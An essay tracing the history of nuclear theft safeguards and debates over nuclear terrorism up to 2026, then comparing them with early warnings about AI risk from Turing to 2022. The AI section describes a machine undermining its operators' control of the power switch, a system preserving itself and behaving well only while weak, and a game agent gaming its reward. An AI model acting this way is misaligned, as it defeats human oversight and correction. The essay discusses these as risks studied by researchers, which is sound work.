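For the first time, the regulations would state what kind of theft a plant handling bomb material had to be able to defeat. Power reactors already had a similar design basis threat, but it concerned sabotage. The new one described both a violent assault by a small, well-trained group with inside help and a conspiracy among employees, but did not give the number of attackers. Companies still had lists of equipment to follow, but they now had to design a complete system against the stated threat and get the NRC to approve it.

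Minogue and Dircks also proposed to relax the rule in several places. They cut the number of armed escorts for a road or rail shipment from nine to seven, still far more than the existing rules required. They dropped the requirement for containers that would resist break-ins, because people questioned whether such containers were available or necessary. They also wanted to replace the proposal's standard of protection, "high assurance", with "reasonable assurance". In July the staff suggested a compromise, and the final rule made high assurance the objective of a company's system. A company could therefore argue that it had pursued the objective and fallen somewhat short.

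Industry commenters still questioned the threat and complained about the cost, though according to the staff they gave no details. The extra licence fees came to only about $108,000 for the whole industry. Universities had a stronger complaint, because some ran small research reactors on highly enriched uranium. Those that held enough of it would have to follow the rule until the NRC finished a separate one it was preparing.

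In 1976 the task force thought upgrading the rule could take four years by routine procedures, or two with an extraordinary effort. The NRC followed routine procedures and issued the upgraded rule later in 1979.

### Rules for other countries

Thieves could take material in one country and use it in another, so American rules could give only partial protection. The IAEA inspected civilian plants abroad, but it was looking for governments that were secretly making weapons, and it relied mainly on accounting for nuclear material. Coleman argued that this did not deter terrorists. A government building an arsenal needs material repeatedly, which gives inspectors many chances to notice, but a terrorist group needs to succeed only once.

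The IAEA had no authority over guards and could only publish recommendations on physical protection, written by experts from member countries. OTA made informal enquiries about Canada, West Germany, Britain, France, Sweden and the Soviet Union, but learned almost nothing about how they guarded their plants. The French claimed that the Algerian war had taught them to build highly effective systems. All six countries claimed that their accounting for nuclear material was at least as accurate as the IAEA required.

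By 1977 the United States required countries that bought American nuclear material or equipment to protect it adequately against theft, and to demand the same from anyone they passed it on to. The NRC also brought its own rules into line with the IAEA's advice. In May 1978 it proposed protection for smaller or less enriched quantities, which American rules had largely ignored. Minogue and Dircks (1979) explained in *Physical Protection of Category II and III Material* that the proposal's main purpose was to show American support for the international recommendations.

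The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in March 1980 but did not take effect until 1987. Its members agreed to meet common standards for protecting civilian material while it crossed borders, to make stealing it a crime, and to prosecute or extradite the thieves. The convention did not set standards for guarding plants inside a member's own territory, where most of the material was. NRC regulations still list its levels of protection for international transport in one appendix and its member countries in another.

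### What the public alarm changed

The AEC issued the 1970 rules before the public controversy began, in response to the Apollo shortage and the advice of the Lumb panel. Its 1973 rules on searches and alarms drew on staff work from 1971, and it proposed them six months before CBS broadcast its programme. Willrich, Taylor and McPhee did not prompt those rules, though they may have made it harder for the industry to weaken them.

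The cause of the federal takeover of transport is harder to identify. The government already had the trucks, and commercial traffic was too small to support a rival service. But in September 1974, after the Rosenbaum report and GAO's audit, the AEC asked Congress for extra money to protect shipments. Although officials and their consultants had produced both documents, publicity gave Congress a reason to read them.

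The 1979 rule is the change most plausibly produced by the alarm. No group had attempted a theft, and the task force knew of none that was planning one. The rule's standard was much closer to the attack that Rosenbaum's team had described, and that the NRDC had pressed the NRC to consider, than to the two armed guards that NRC staff were defending in February 1976. Without outside pressure the NRC would probably still have defined a threat in writing, because GAO had been asking regulators since 1973 to define what a plant must be able to do, and Builder also had doubts. But it would probably have stopped at three robbers, which the task force noted would have required little more than writing down the existing standard.

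The process was slow despite public pressure. Under the staff's timetable, the companies would finish most of the work around the spring of 1981, about seven years after Rosenbaum's team had called for immediate steps.

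## What became of the warning, 1980 to 2026

By the time companies were implementing the NRC's 1979 rule, the public had largely stopped worrying about stolen plutonium. The fear returned after the Soviet Union broke up and grew much stronger after September 2001, when people pictured attackers who wanted to kill thousands. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb, and specialists still disagree about why.

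### Why the alarm faded

On 28 March 1979, twelve days after the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to approve the new rule, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In 1974 Higinbotham had noticed that safeguards had drawn public attention away from reactor safety, and the accident probably did more than anything else to reverse that shift. Families near the plant had left their homes, while the theft of bomb material was still only a possibility. Taylor sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

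The danger he had described was also growing more slowly than he had expected. Carter had deferred plutonium recycling in 1977. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company took up commercial reprocessing, so campaigners had no new plutonium plants to oppose. The NRC could point to a stricter rule, and nobody had tried to steal material for a bomb.

Nuclear fear did not decline, but its focus shifted to war between the superpowers. At various times in the 1980s, between 20 and 37 per cent of Americans told pollsters that the threat of nuclear war was the country's most important problem, according to a chapter by the political scientist John Mueller. Mueller thinks Americans have long exaggerated nuclear dangers, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, published the chapter. In 1982 *The New Yorker*, which had introduced Taylor to general readers, ran Jonathan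 Schell's essay on nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth*.

### Taylor and the university reactor

Taylor kept working on nuclear theft after the public had lost interest. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to renew the licence for a small research reactor that ran on weapon-grade uranium. In his *Declaration of Dr. Theodore B. Taylor* (January 1983), Taylor told the NRC's licensing board that it should not let the university hold kilograms of this uranium.

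As Taylor understood it, UCLA had first asked for 9,400 grams of uranium-235 and then reduced the request to 4,999 grams, one gram below the 5 kg threshold for strict physical protection rules. Taylor considered even the smaller amount excessive. He thought it credible that people might break into a university reactor for its fuel, especially if a black market existed. Even a small quantity could make a blackmailer's threat more convincing.

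He argued that the university would lose little by switching to fuel enriched to 20 per cent. Highly enriched fuel gave somewhat more neutrons for experiments, but UCLA could partly make up the difference by running the reactor at slightly higher power. He favoured a type of fuel he had helped design at General Atomic, which he also thought was safer in an accident. He had left the company in 1964, though the university could still have suspected him of favouring his own work. His case against weapon-grade uranium did not depend on which replacement UCLA chose.

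In 1974 Taylor and Willrich had proposed guarding such material well. By 1983 Taylor wanted most users to do without it, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who asked for more than a few hundred grams. He was less sure about the small plutonium source that UCLA also wanted to keep. He wanted the university to show that it still needed the source, but said he could not tell whether it should have better security than dangerous viruses in a laboratory.

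Governments later adopted much of this policy for research reactors. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Graham Allison (2018) counted more than fifty civilian reactors that had closed or switched to low-enriched uranium since 2004. Allison, a Harvard professor and former Pentagon official, became after 2001 the best-known writer on nuclear terrorism.

### RAND looks again

Jenkins and three colleagues at RAND returned to his question in 1988 in *The Threat of Nuclear Terrorism* (DeLeon, Hoffman and colleagues, 1988). The report dealt mainly with attacks on American nuclear weapons, at home or abroad, rather than thefts from private plants. In 1977, Blair and Brewer had accused the government of neglecting the danger of such attacks.

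The four still thought serious acts of nuclear terrorism unlikely. But the world now had more warheads and more plutonium, some governments were sponsoring terrorists, and indiscriminate attacks had become more severe. Since Jenkins was one of the four, the study was not an independent check on his earlier view. Bruce Hoffman, another of the four, soon challenged that view.

### Thefts after the Soviet collapse

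When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, some 22,000 short-range nuclear weapons were spread across 14 of its 15 republics, by Allison's count. Another 3,200 long-range weapons were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. That December Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, warned that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of their weapons, they could lose as many as 250. Congress paid for a programme, led by the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that helped Russia to collect and secure the weapons. Twenty-five years later, nobody had found a loose one.

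Plutonium and enriched uranium were harder to control. Soviet security had relied on closed borders, well-paid nuclear workers and the secret police, much as the AEC had once relied on the honesty of its licensees. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many workers and guards earned less than $200 a month. Thieves took kilograms of weapon-usable material in several confirmed cases. In 1998 insiders at a large Russian weapons site plotted to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, but the authorities stopped them before it left the site.

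These cases support Taylor's claim that badly guarded material would be stolen. They give less support to his fear of what would follow, because no public record shows that any of the stolen material reached a terrorist group. The thieves apparently had trouble finding buyers, although Commissioner Larson had expected in 1969 that a supply of stolen material would create a market.

### Terrorists who wanted many deaths

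In the 1990s some groups stopped behaving as Jenkins had described. Islamist militants bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and in 1995 the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. According to Miller, Hoffman cited these attacks to argue that terrorists with religious aims would kill on a larger scale than the nationalists and revolutionaries of the 1970s, and that some were willing to die doing it.

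On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners, about twenty times the toll of the deadliest terrorist incident OTA had found in the 50 years before 1977. Officials began to take seriously plots they had considered far-fetched. American troops in Afghanistan then found crude diagrams of a nuclear weapon, though these left out critical steps. Former CIA director George Tenet wrote in 2007 that al-Qaeda's leaders "desperately want" a nuclear attack.

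Jenkins changed his mind about what terrorists wanted. In 2006 he wrote that many, though not all, now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He had never claimed that the restraint he saw in the groups of the 1970s would last, and in RAND's *Nuclear Terror* (2007) he wrote that it had begun to weaken in the 1980s.

The change also made his analysis of nuclear blackmail less relevant. By 2007 analysts expected a group with a nuclear weapon to use it without warning, and a group that made no demands would not face the difficulties of blackmail.

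Jenkins still thought an attack unlikely. In his 2008 book, which Miller reviewed, he called it a "long-shot possibility", and by then his reasons were mainly practical. Al-Qaeda clearly wanted to kill on a large scale, but he doubted it could get a bomb. He also noted that Chechen separatists had apparently made a device to spread radioactive material in 1995 but had not tried to set it off.

He estimated that the worst terrorist attacks had become ten times deadlier about every fifteen years. If that trend had continued after 2001, an attack around 2016 would have killed about 30,000 people, but no attack has come close. The trend was based on a few extreme events, so it was a poor guide to the next one.

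### How likely, and how bad?

In 2016 Jenkins and John Lauder, who had run the CIA's centre on the spread of weapons, disagreed mainly over how much separate attention nuclear terrorism deserved. Jenkins treated it as part of the larger problem of governments acquiring nuclear weapons. He argued that if governments kept other states from getting the bomb and secured existing weapons and material, they would also deal with most of the terrorist danger. Lauder thought the terrorist threat was growing and that governments should prepare for it at once. Both wanted nuclear material well protected.

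People who rate the danger highly often begin with the damage an attack could do. In 2003 Matthew Bunn and two co-authors estimated that a 10-kiloton bomb in Manhattan on a working day could kill half a million people and cause about $1 trillion in direct economic damage. Bunn later called this a rough estimate from a fairly crude analysis. The death toll is at least 25 times Jenkins's 1979 estimate for the blast of a smaller, cruder bomb.

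Allison went further, writing in a 2004 book that, without much stronger action, terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen, and lost. The investor Warren Buffett, who had praised the book, would not let his companies insure against nuclear terrorism.

In 2018 Allison argued that losing the bet did not prove him wrong, because a coin weighted slightly towards heads still lands tails almost half the time. He judged that governments had done a great deal to reduce the risk since 2004, but that other changes had raised it by as much. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan was building small ones for use near its border with India, and Russia and the United States had largely stopped working together to protect nuclear material after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. He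 again put the chance of an attack at 51 per cent or more, by the end of 2024, but that period also passed without one.

Allison was right that one quiet decade proves little, but it is some evidence against his forecast. Suppose someone in 2004 thought the true chance was equally likely to be 51 per cent a decade, as Allison believed, or 1 per cent, as a sceptic might say. That person should give Allison's figure a probability of about one in three after one quiet decade and about one in five after two. The first decade was also a weaker test, because Allison had made his forecast conditional on governments not doing much more. In 2018 he took into account everything they had done and still expected an attack, so government action is a weaker explanation for the second failure.

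Mueller thinks forecasts like these have been wrong for a long time. He quotes Taylor saying in the 1970s that it was already too late to prevent "a few bombs, here and there, now and then". In Mueller's account, terrorists would have to complete a long series of difficult steps, and failing at any one would end the plot. Guards would resist an armed raid, and the police would give chase at once. Bribing insiders would mean paying several people, any of whom might betray the group or sell it useless material. Mueller also doubts a government would give terrorists a bomb, since investigators might trace it, and quotes Bunn in support.

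In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison called Mueller the most vocal skeptic and replied that officials and intelligence analysts almost unanimously considered the danger real. But their agreement is limited evidence, because they relied on much of the same intelligence and had reason to fear being blamed for missing a threat. Allison's stronger evidence was that North Korea had sold dangerous nuclear technology abroad by helping Syria build a reactor that could make plutonium, though the buyer was a government, not a terrorist group.

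In *Fear and Nuclear Terrorism*, Leonard Weiss, a Stanford-affiliated scholar, accepted that fear of nuclear weapons was rational but thought the data did not justify extending that fear to terrorists. He found almost no evidence that any group had worked seriously towards getting a weapon, by theft or otherwise. He also worried that concern about nuclear terrorism distracted people from the risk of nuclear war, which had nearly happened several times and would do far more damage.

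Exaggerated fear also does harm. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to destroy weapons that turned out not to exist, and Mueller puts the deaths in that war at well over 100,000. Jenkins accused the government of using the fear of terrorism to weaken civil liberties. Ayres had predicted in 1975 that civil liberties would be weakened, but expected plutonium fuel to be the cause.

### The trafficking record

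The IAEA has kept a database of lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material since the 1990s. Member countries reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 359 of these, nearly 8 per cent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, but the IAEA could not determine the intent behind another 24 per cent.

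Nuclear material, such as uranium or plutonium, accounted for 14 per cent of the incidents, and its share has been falling over the long term. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which cannot be used to make a nuclear bomb. Police have seized weapon-usable material several times, but mostly in grams, and they last seized kilograms of it in 1994. Most traffickers planned badly and had little technical skill, although a few in the past decade seemed better organised.

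The yearly total of incidents reported to the IAEA is a poor measure of terrorism. Countries reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) cites the agency's explanation that much of the increase came from late reports of older cases. The IAEA (2025) considered only three of the 147 incidents likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

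Transport remains a weak point, as GAO found in 1974. Of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, almost 55 per cent happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70 per cent. Transport thefts and attempts have averaged about 12 a year since 1993. The IAEA estimates that carriers make 20 million shipments of radioactive material annually, so reported thefts and attempts affect fewer than one shipment in a million, though most of these shipments would be of little use to a bomb-maker. Countries report voluntarily, and nobody knows how many illegal sales succeed.

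### New reactors and old plutonium

Several companies are designing reactors that need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, more than ordinary power reactors use. This fuel still counts as low-enriched uranium because it is below 20 per cent. In 2024 five specialists argued in the journal *Science* that the upper part of this range could be used in a weapon and that regulators should reconsider the limit. They included Richard Garwin, who had worked out the design of the first hydrogen bomb, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Supporters of the new fuel can reply that governments have treated 20 per cent as the dividing line for decades. Taylor used the same line in 1983, when he recommended 20 per cent fuel to UCLA as much safer, though not harmless.

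Plutonium fuel has also returned to American policy. In October 2025 the Energy Department invited companies to apply for up to 19 tonnes of surplus plutonium from the weapons programme (Wilkins, 2025, *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*). Lyman said he would worry less if he could trust the government to impose the right standards. In late May 2026 the department chose Oklo, Exodys Energy, SHINE, Standard Nuclear and Flibe Energy for advanced negotiations over 19.7 tonnes.

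The amount of plutonium on offer is about twenty times what private licensees probably held in 1975. The Department of Energy (2026) presents the plan as a way to turn a multibillion-dollar waste liability into an energy asset. It had earlier planned to dilute the plutonium and bury it in New Mexico.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to President Trump that the United States had avoided using plutonium commercially for five decades to keep it from other governments and terrorists. He also claimed that burying the plutonium would cost $29 billion less than turning it into fuel (Nilsen 2026, *Letting private companies use Cold War-era plutonium could set a dangerous precedent*). The department answered that it would not transfer any plutonium until a company had met every federal safeguard.

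The argument over who should pay for security has also returned. Gardner reported for Reuters in June 2026, in *Le plutonium, substance extrêmement dangereuse, n'apporte pas de solution miracle*, that the department did not intend to pay for the special security measures the plutonium would need. The department also expected most workers at a site handling plutonium to hold the highest level of clearance. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, thought the cost of protecting the plutonium from terrorists might be prohibitive. Oklo wants to use it as a temporary fuel while American enrichment plants expand.

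The companies also lack a ready market, since the country has no reactors running on mixed-oxide fuel (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*). However, the Energy Department says it will require detailed protection plans before it hands over any material, which is a better order of decisions than the AEC's in 1974.

### Two readings of the missing attack

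One explanation for why terrorists have not carried out a nuclear attack is that the specialists overstated the danger. On this view, terrorists either did not want a nuclear bomb or could not make one, and better security made little difference. The other explanation is that governments listened and removed much of the danger. By Allison's count, 52 countries had weapon-usable material in 1991 and 24 had it by 2016. An amendment that came into force that year extended the 1980 convention on physical protection to material stored and used inside a country.

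Neither explanation fits the record completely. Higinbotham's point that no known terrorist had tried to steal from the AEC's plants supports the first, but it applies less to al-Qaeda, which wanted mass casualties. In Russia in the 1990s, security collapsed and thefts followed, so guards clearly affected whether people stole material. But the thefts did not lead to a bomb, which suggests the later steps were also difficult or the thieves could not find the right buyers.

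Allison credits al-Qaeda's failure mostly to the military campaign that killed or captured its leaders and destroyed its bases in Afghanistan. If he is right, the group had the motive and might have found the material, but lost the time and safety it needed. The danger would then have been real, but safeguards would not have been the main reason it passed.

Good safeguards could also work without leaving evidence. Charles Ferguson, in the Nautilus Institute's *Manifestations of Power in Understanding the Risks of Nuclear and Radiological Terrorism*, suggested that many groups avoid nuclear methods because they dislike attacks that are likely to fail. A guarded vault makes failure more likely, so it may lead a group to choose a truck bomb before it makes any plan the police could discover. Counting foiled raids would then understate the effect of the guards.

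The best evidence would come from the groups themselves, through captured papers or interrogations. If it showed that several groups had looked for material and given up because they could not get it, safeguards would deserve much of the credit. If it showed that groups had usually dropped the idea because they preferred ordinary weapons, or had failed at the technical work first, the warnings would look overstated. The diagrams from Afghanistan point to technical failure, but they come from only one group. Much of the other evidence is probably secret, as it was in the Apollo case.

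The second explanation would also gain support if thefts of weapon-usable material had fallen most at sites where governments improved protection, and little elsewhere. The decline in nuclear cases recorded by the IAEA is consistent with this, but the agency links its trends to changes in detection and reporting as well as to cooperation on security. By early 2002 about half of America's nuclear power plants had failed to repel mock attacks by a small force, yet no terrorists had exploited the weaknesses. This favours the first explanation, although it concerns sabotage rather than theft.

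The two explanations lead to different advice for material that is already well guarded. A company that received surplus plutonium could spend less on guards without much risk if the danger was overstated, but doing so could bring the danger back if safeguards had removed it. Jenkins and Mueller, the most prominent doubters, offer little support for taking that chance. Jenkins wanted governments to secure their stocks and remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors, and Mueller lists better safeguards among the reasons that a theft would probably fail.

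## Early warnings about AI risk, 1951 to 2022, compared with Taylor's years of private warning

In 1951, fifteen years before Taylor turned against nuclear weapons, Alan Turing warned that machines might take control. Taylor's warning stayed mostly among officials and specialists for seven years and then became a national controversy. Turing and those who followed him gave their warnings in public from the start, on the radio and in journals and magazines, but for six decades few computer scientists took them seriously.

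### A radio talk and an article in *Science*

Turing helped break German codes during the war and worked out much of the theory behind computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, he predicted that machines able to learn would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The programme's regular panel, which included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, was well able to argue with him, but nobody could test a claim about machines that did not exist.

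Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a fuller case. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a December 1959 lecture to American scientists, which became *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People who believed this assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

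Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that IBM had developed. It scored possible moves by weighing several factors, such as the number of pieces gained, and adjusted the weights towards those that had won past games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines had already escaped the fully effective control of their makers.

He then argued that people might understand a machine's actions only after it was too late to interfere, because machines work so much faster than humans can think. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also expected the military to train machines on war games to decide when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine could win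 on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that anyone who used a machine they could not stop in time had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

To make sure of this, he asked only that scientists use their imagination to examine where new techniques might lead. He suggested no rule, agency or inspection.

### The programmer's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel held that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show belong to the programmer or follow from rules the programmer wrote. He added that, apart from rare malfunctions, a machine cannot do anything until someone has told it how.

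Samuel was right about the programs of 1960, and Wiener had conceded that the checkers program could weigh only a fixed list of factors. But Samuel's reply did not address the bottle factory, which has no will either and does exactly what its owner told it to do. The loss occurs because the instruction differs from what the owner wanted. Wiener's fables were about magic that grants wishes too literally, so he could accept everything Samuel wrote about genies and still be worried.

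Taylor, who raised the nuclear alarm, had designed bombs, and the engineers who doubted him never had. In the AI case, the doubter was Samuel, who had built the learning program. He knew it better than Wiener did, but he also worked for a company that sold computers. Both men agreed that the program could beat its author, so further tests of it would not have settled their argument.

Newspapers reported both the warnings and the reassurances. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, an article hostile to such warnings, reproduces one headline about thinking machines being "held evil" and another in which IBM's experts reassure the public. In a later interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (U.S. News & World Report), Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand. He blamed intellectual laziness, because many people did not know what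 machines could and could not do. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune* that October, began with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines, so a reader could easily take the fear for an old superstition.

Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments written for a mathematician at Pittsburgh, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later view as an "almost paranoid obsession" and Wiener's fears as largely unjustified. He granted that computers had overcome many of the limits Wiener once saw in them and expected them to take over more human work, but he thought critics were blaming the computer for people's failings. Up to 1981 the evidence favored Samuel, since no machine had done anything of the kind Wiener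 feared.

### Good's explosion

The British mathematician Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, described how machines might quickly surpass people. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

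The argument depends on how much each machine can improve on the last. If every new design is 10 per cent better than the one before, the machine is more than 100 times as good as the first after 50 rounds. If the gain halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many rounds follow. Nobody in the 1960s could say which case was more realistic, and Good's definition does not settle the question.

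Good was less alarmed than people who quote him often suggest. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* records that Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, as were many forecasts about plutonium. Like Taylor, Good came to fear something he had once wanted to hasten. According to the writer James Barrat, he wrote in a private note in 1998 that the word "survival" in his opening claim should perhaps be replaced with "extinction".

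By 1970 Good was thinking about safeguards. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes him on the proposal to keep a hand on the power switch. Good objected that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the implications and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The organisation that came closest to the association he wanted was founded in 2000.

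### Bill Joy's comparison with plutonium

The next warning to reach a large audience came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had written software that much of the internet ran on. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine, he wrote that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines could drive humanity to extinction. He thought computers might have the power needed for human-level intelligence by about 2030.

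Joy compared these technologies with nuclear weapons. A bomb-maker needed protected information and rare materials that were effectively unavailable. For the new technologies, he argued, knowledge alone would be enough, and knowledge can be copied freely. Willrich and Taylor had relied on guarding nuclear material, but if Joy was right, the new technologies would have no equivalent material to guard.

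He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder than with nuclear weapons because companies would be doing the research, and that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. Ayres had raised a similar objection to plutonium fuel. Joy also thought nuclear technology had divided fairly neatly into civilian and military uses, which overlooked the 1970s dispute over a civilian fuel that thieves could put into a bomb.

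Some of Joy's colleagues told him that experts had written about all of this before and that universities were full of bioethicists. Joy answered that knowing about a danger is no reason for failing to act on it. Specialists had responded similarly to McPhee's book, but in 1974 Congress was already reading the auditors' reports. Joy raised his concerns at the Aspen Institute and suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up, but neither body could issue regulations.

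Others disputed the forecast itself. Brown and Duguid, who called Joy an awe-inspiring technologist, objected that people who predict the future from technology alone leave out how society responds to it. They began their reply with the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear reactor in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. The household reactors never came, which supports Brown and Duguid's objection. The nuclear example is weaker support for ignoring warnings, since society responded to the risk of plutonium theft partly by listening to the people who were worried about it.

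### Yudkowsky's circle and Bostrom's book

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, the year of Joy's essay. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI because he expected it to benefit everyone. Within a few years he had decided that such a system would probably be disastrous unless its designers gave it the right goals, and that almost nobody was working on how to do that.

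His central argument addressed what Samuel's reply to Wiener had left out. A machine could be dangerous without the resentment or lust for power that people tend to imagine, which a computer has no reason to feel. The Singularity Institute called talk of a robot rebellion science fiction and located the danger in indifference. A powerful system might use up scarce resources that people need while pursuing some other goal. The institute did not claim to know when such a system would arrive.

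Few people took part in this discussion. According to Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, much of it had begun on the Extropians mailing list, whose subscribers agreed to keep their earliest exchanges private. His timeline also shows why outsiders associated the subject with fiction, since it includes several novels and a 1921 Czech play in which robots destroy humanity, alongside Turing and Good. Taylor had also talked mostly to specialists for years, but those specialists included the officials responsible for the nuclear material.

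In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out these ideas systematically in *Superintelligence*. He argued that a system could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, so intelligence would not make it kind. Whatever its goal, the system would usually have reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. A system that understood its position might also behave well only while it was weak, so good behaviour in testing would prove little. Bostrom did not claim that any of this was imminent.

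The book brought the argument to people with money and influence. The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers, began signing an open letter that called for research to keep AI reliable and beneficial. Its wording was mild enough that people who disagreed about the risk of catastrophe could sign it.

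### Overpopulation on Mars

Two months later Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in a remark people still quote that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng allowed that the problem might arise one day, but he argued that nobody could usefully work on it so early and that the worry distracted people from nearer problems such as lost jobs.

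Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable, whereas nobody was planning to move billions of people to Mars. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

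The two men disagreed over how long safety work takes compared with the time available for it. Nuclear engineers had faced a similar question in 1974, when the AEC wanted to approve plutonium fuel before choosing the safeguards. Its critics replied that security would be cheaper and stricter if the rules came before the plants. Ng's best answer to this comparison would have been that the AEC's critics knew how a plutonium plant worked, while in 2015 no one knew how a superintelligent machine would work.

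In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, reported in *MIT Technology Review* that he had asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition. Eighty replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5 per cent put it beyond the foreseeable horizon. His headline stated that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

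Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Someone could answer "more than 25 years" and still be worried. The same answers also show that 60 of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence eventually. Dafoe and Russell also objected that Bostrom's case rested on how hard such a system would be to control, not on an early date.

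Their argument was the stronger one, because the headline claimed something the poll had not measured. But Etzioni had reason to distrust the earlier survey that Bostrom relied on. Many of its respondents came from conferences on the theory of AI and on human-level AI, whose attendees were likely to take the subject seriously, and only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers it approached had replied.

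### What researchers believed

A better poll came in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences. About one in five of those invited replied, 352 in all. Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent.

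In the summer of 2022 the same project polled 738 researchers, about 17 per cent of those it contacted. The median estimate was still 5 per cent, but 48 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 to 69 per cent. In another survey that year, by Julian Michael and colleagues, 36 per cent of specialists in language processing agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

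By 2022, a worry that Ng had compared with crowding on Mars was a common minority view among the people building AI systems, though most of them still thought a catastrophe unlikely. The survey numbers are poor estimates of the danger, because most of the researchers approached did not reply and the answers shifted too much with the wording to establish the probability of something that has never happened. In the 2016 survey, the forecast for machines doing every task better than humans was 45 years, but it was over 120 years when Grace's team asked about automating every job.

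Higinbotham had made a related point in 1974, when he separated whether a group could build a bomb from whether anyone would. Bomb designers could answer only the first question. AI researchers in 2022 had even less experience to draw on than the bomb designers, since none of them had built the kind of machine the question described.

### What outsiders could check

Other weapon designers could judge Taylor's claim about bombs, and GAO's auditors had tested the guarding themselves. People who warned about AI risk had nothing comparable to show until well into the 2010s. Readers had to judge whether each step in an argument about a future machine seemed plausible.

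One step did become testable. In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing video game. The designers rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It never finished, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. This was a small-scale example of the problem Wiener had illustrated with his bottle factory, and the video of it was public.

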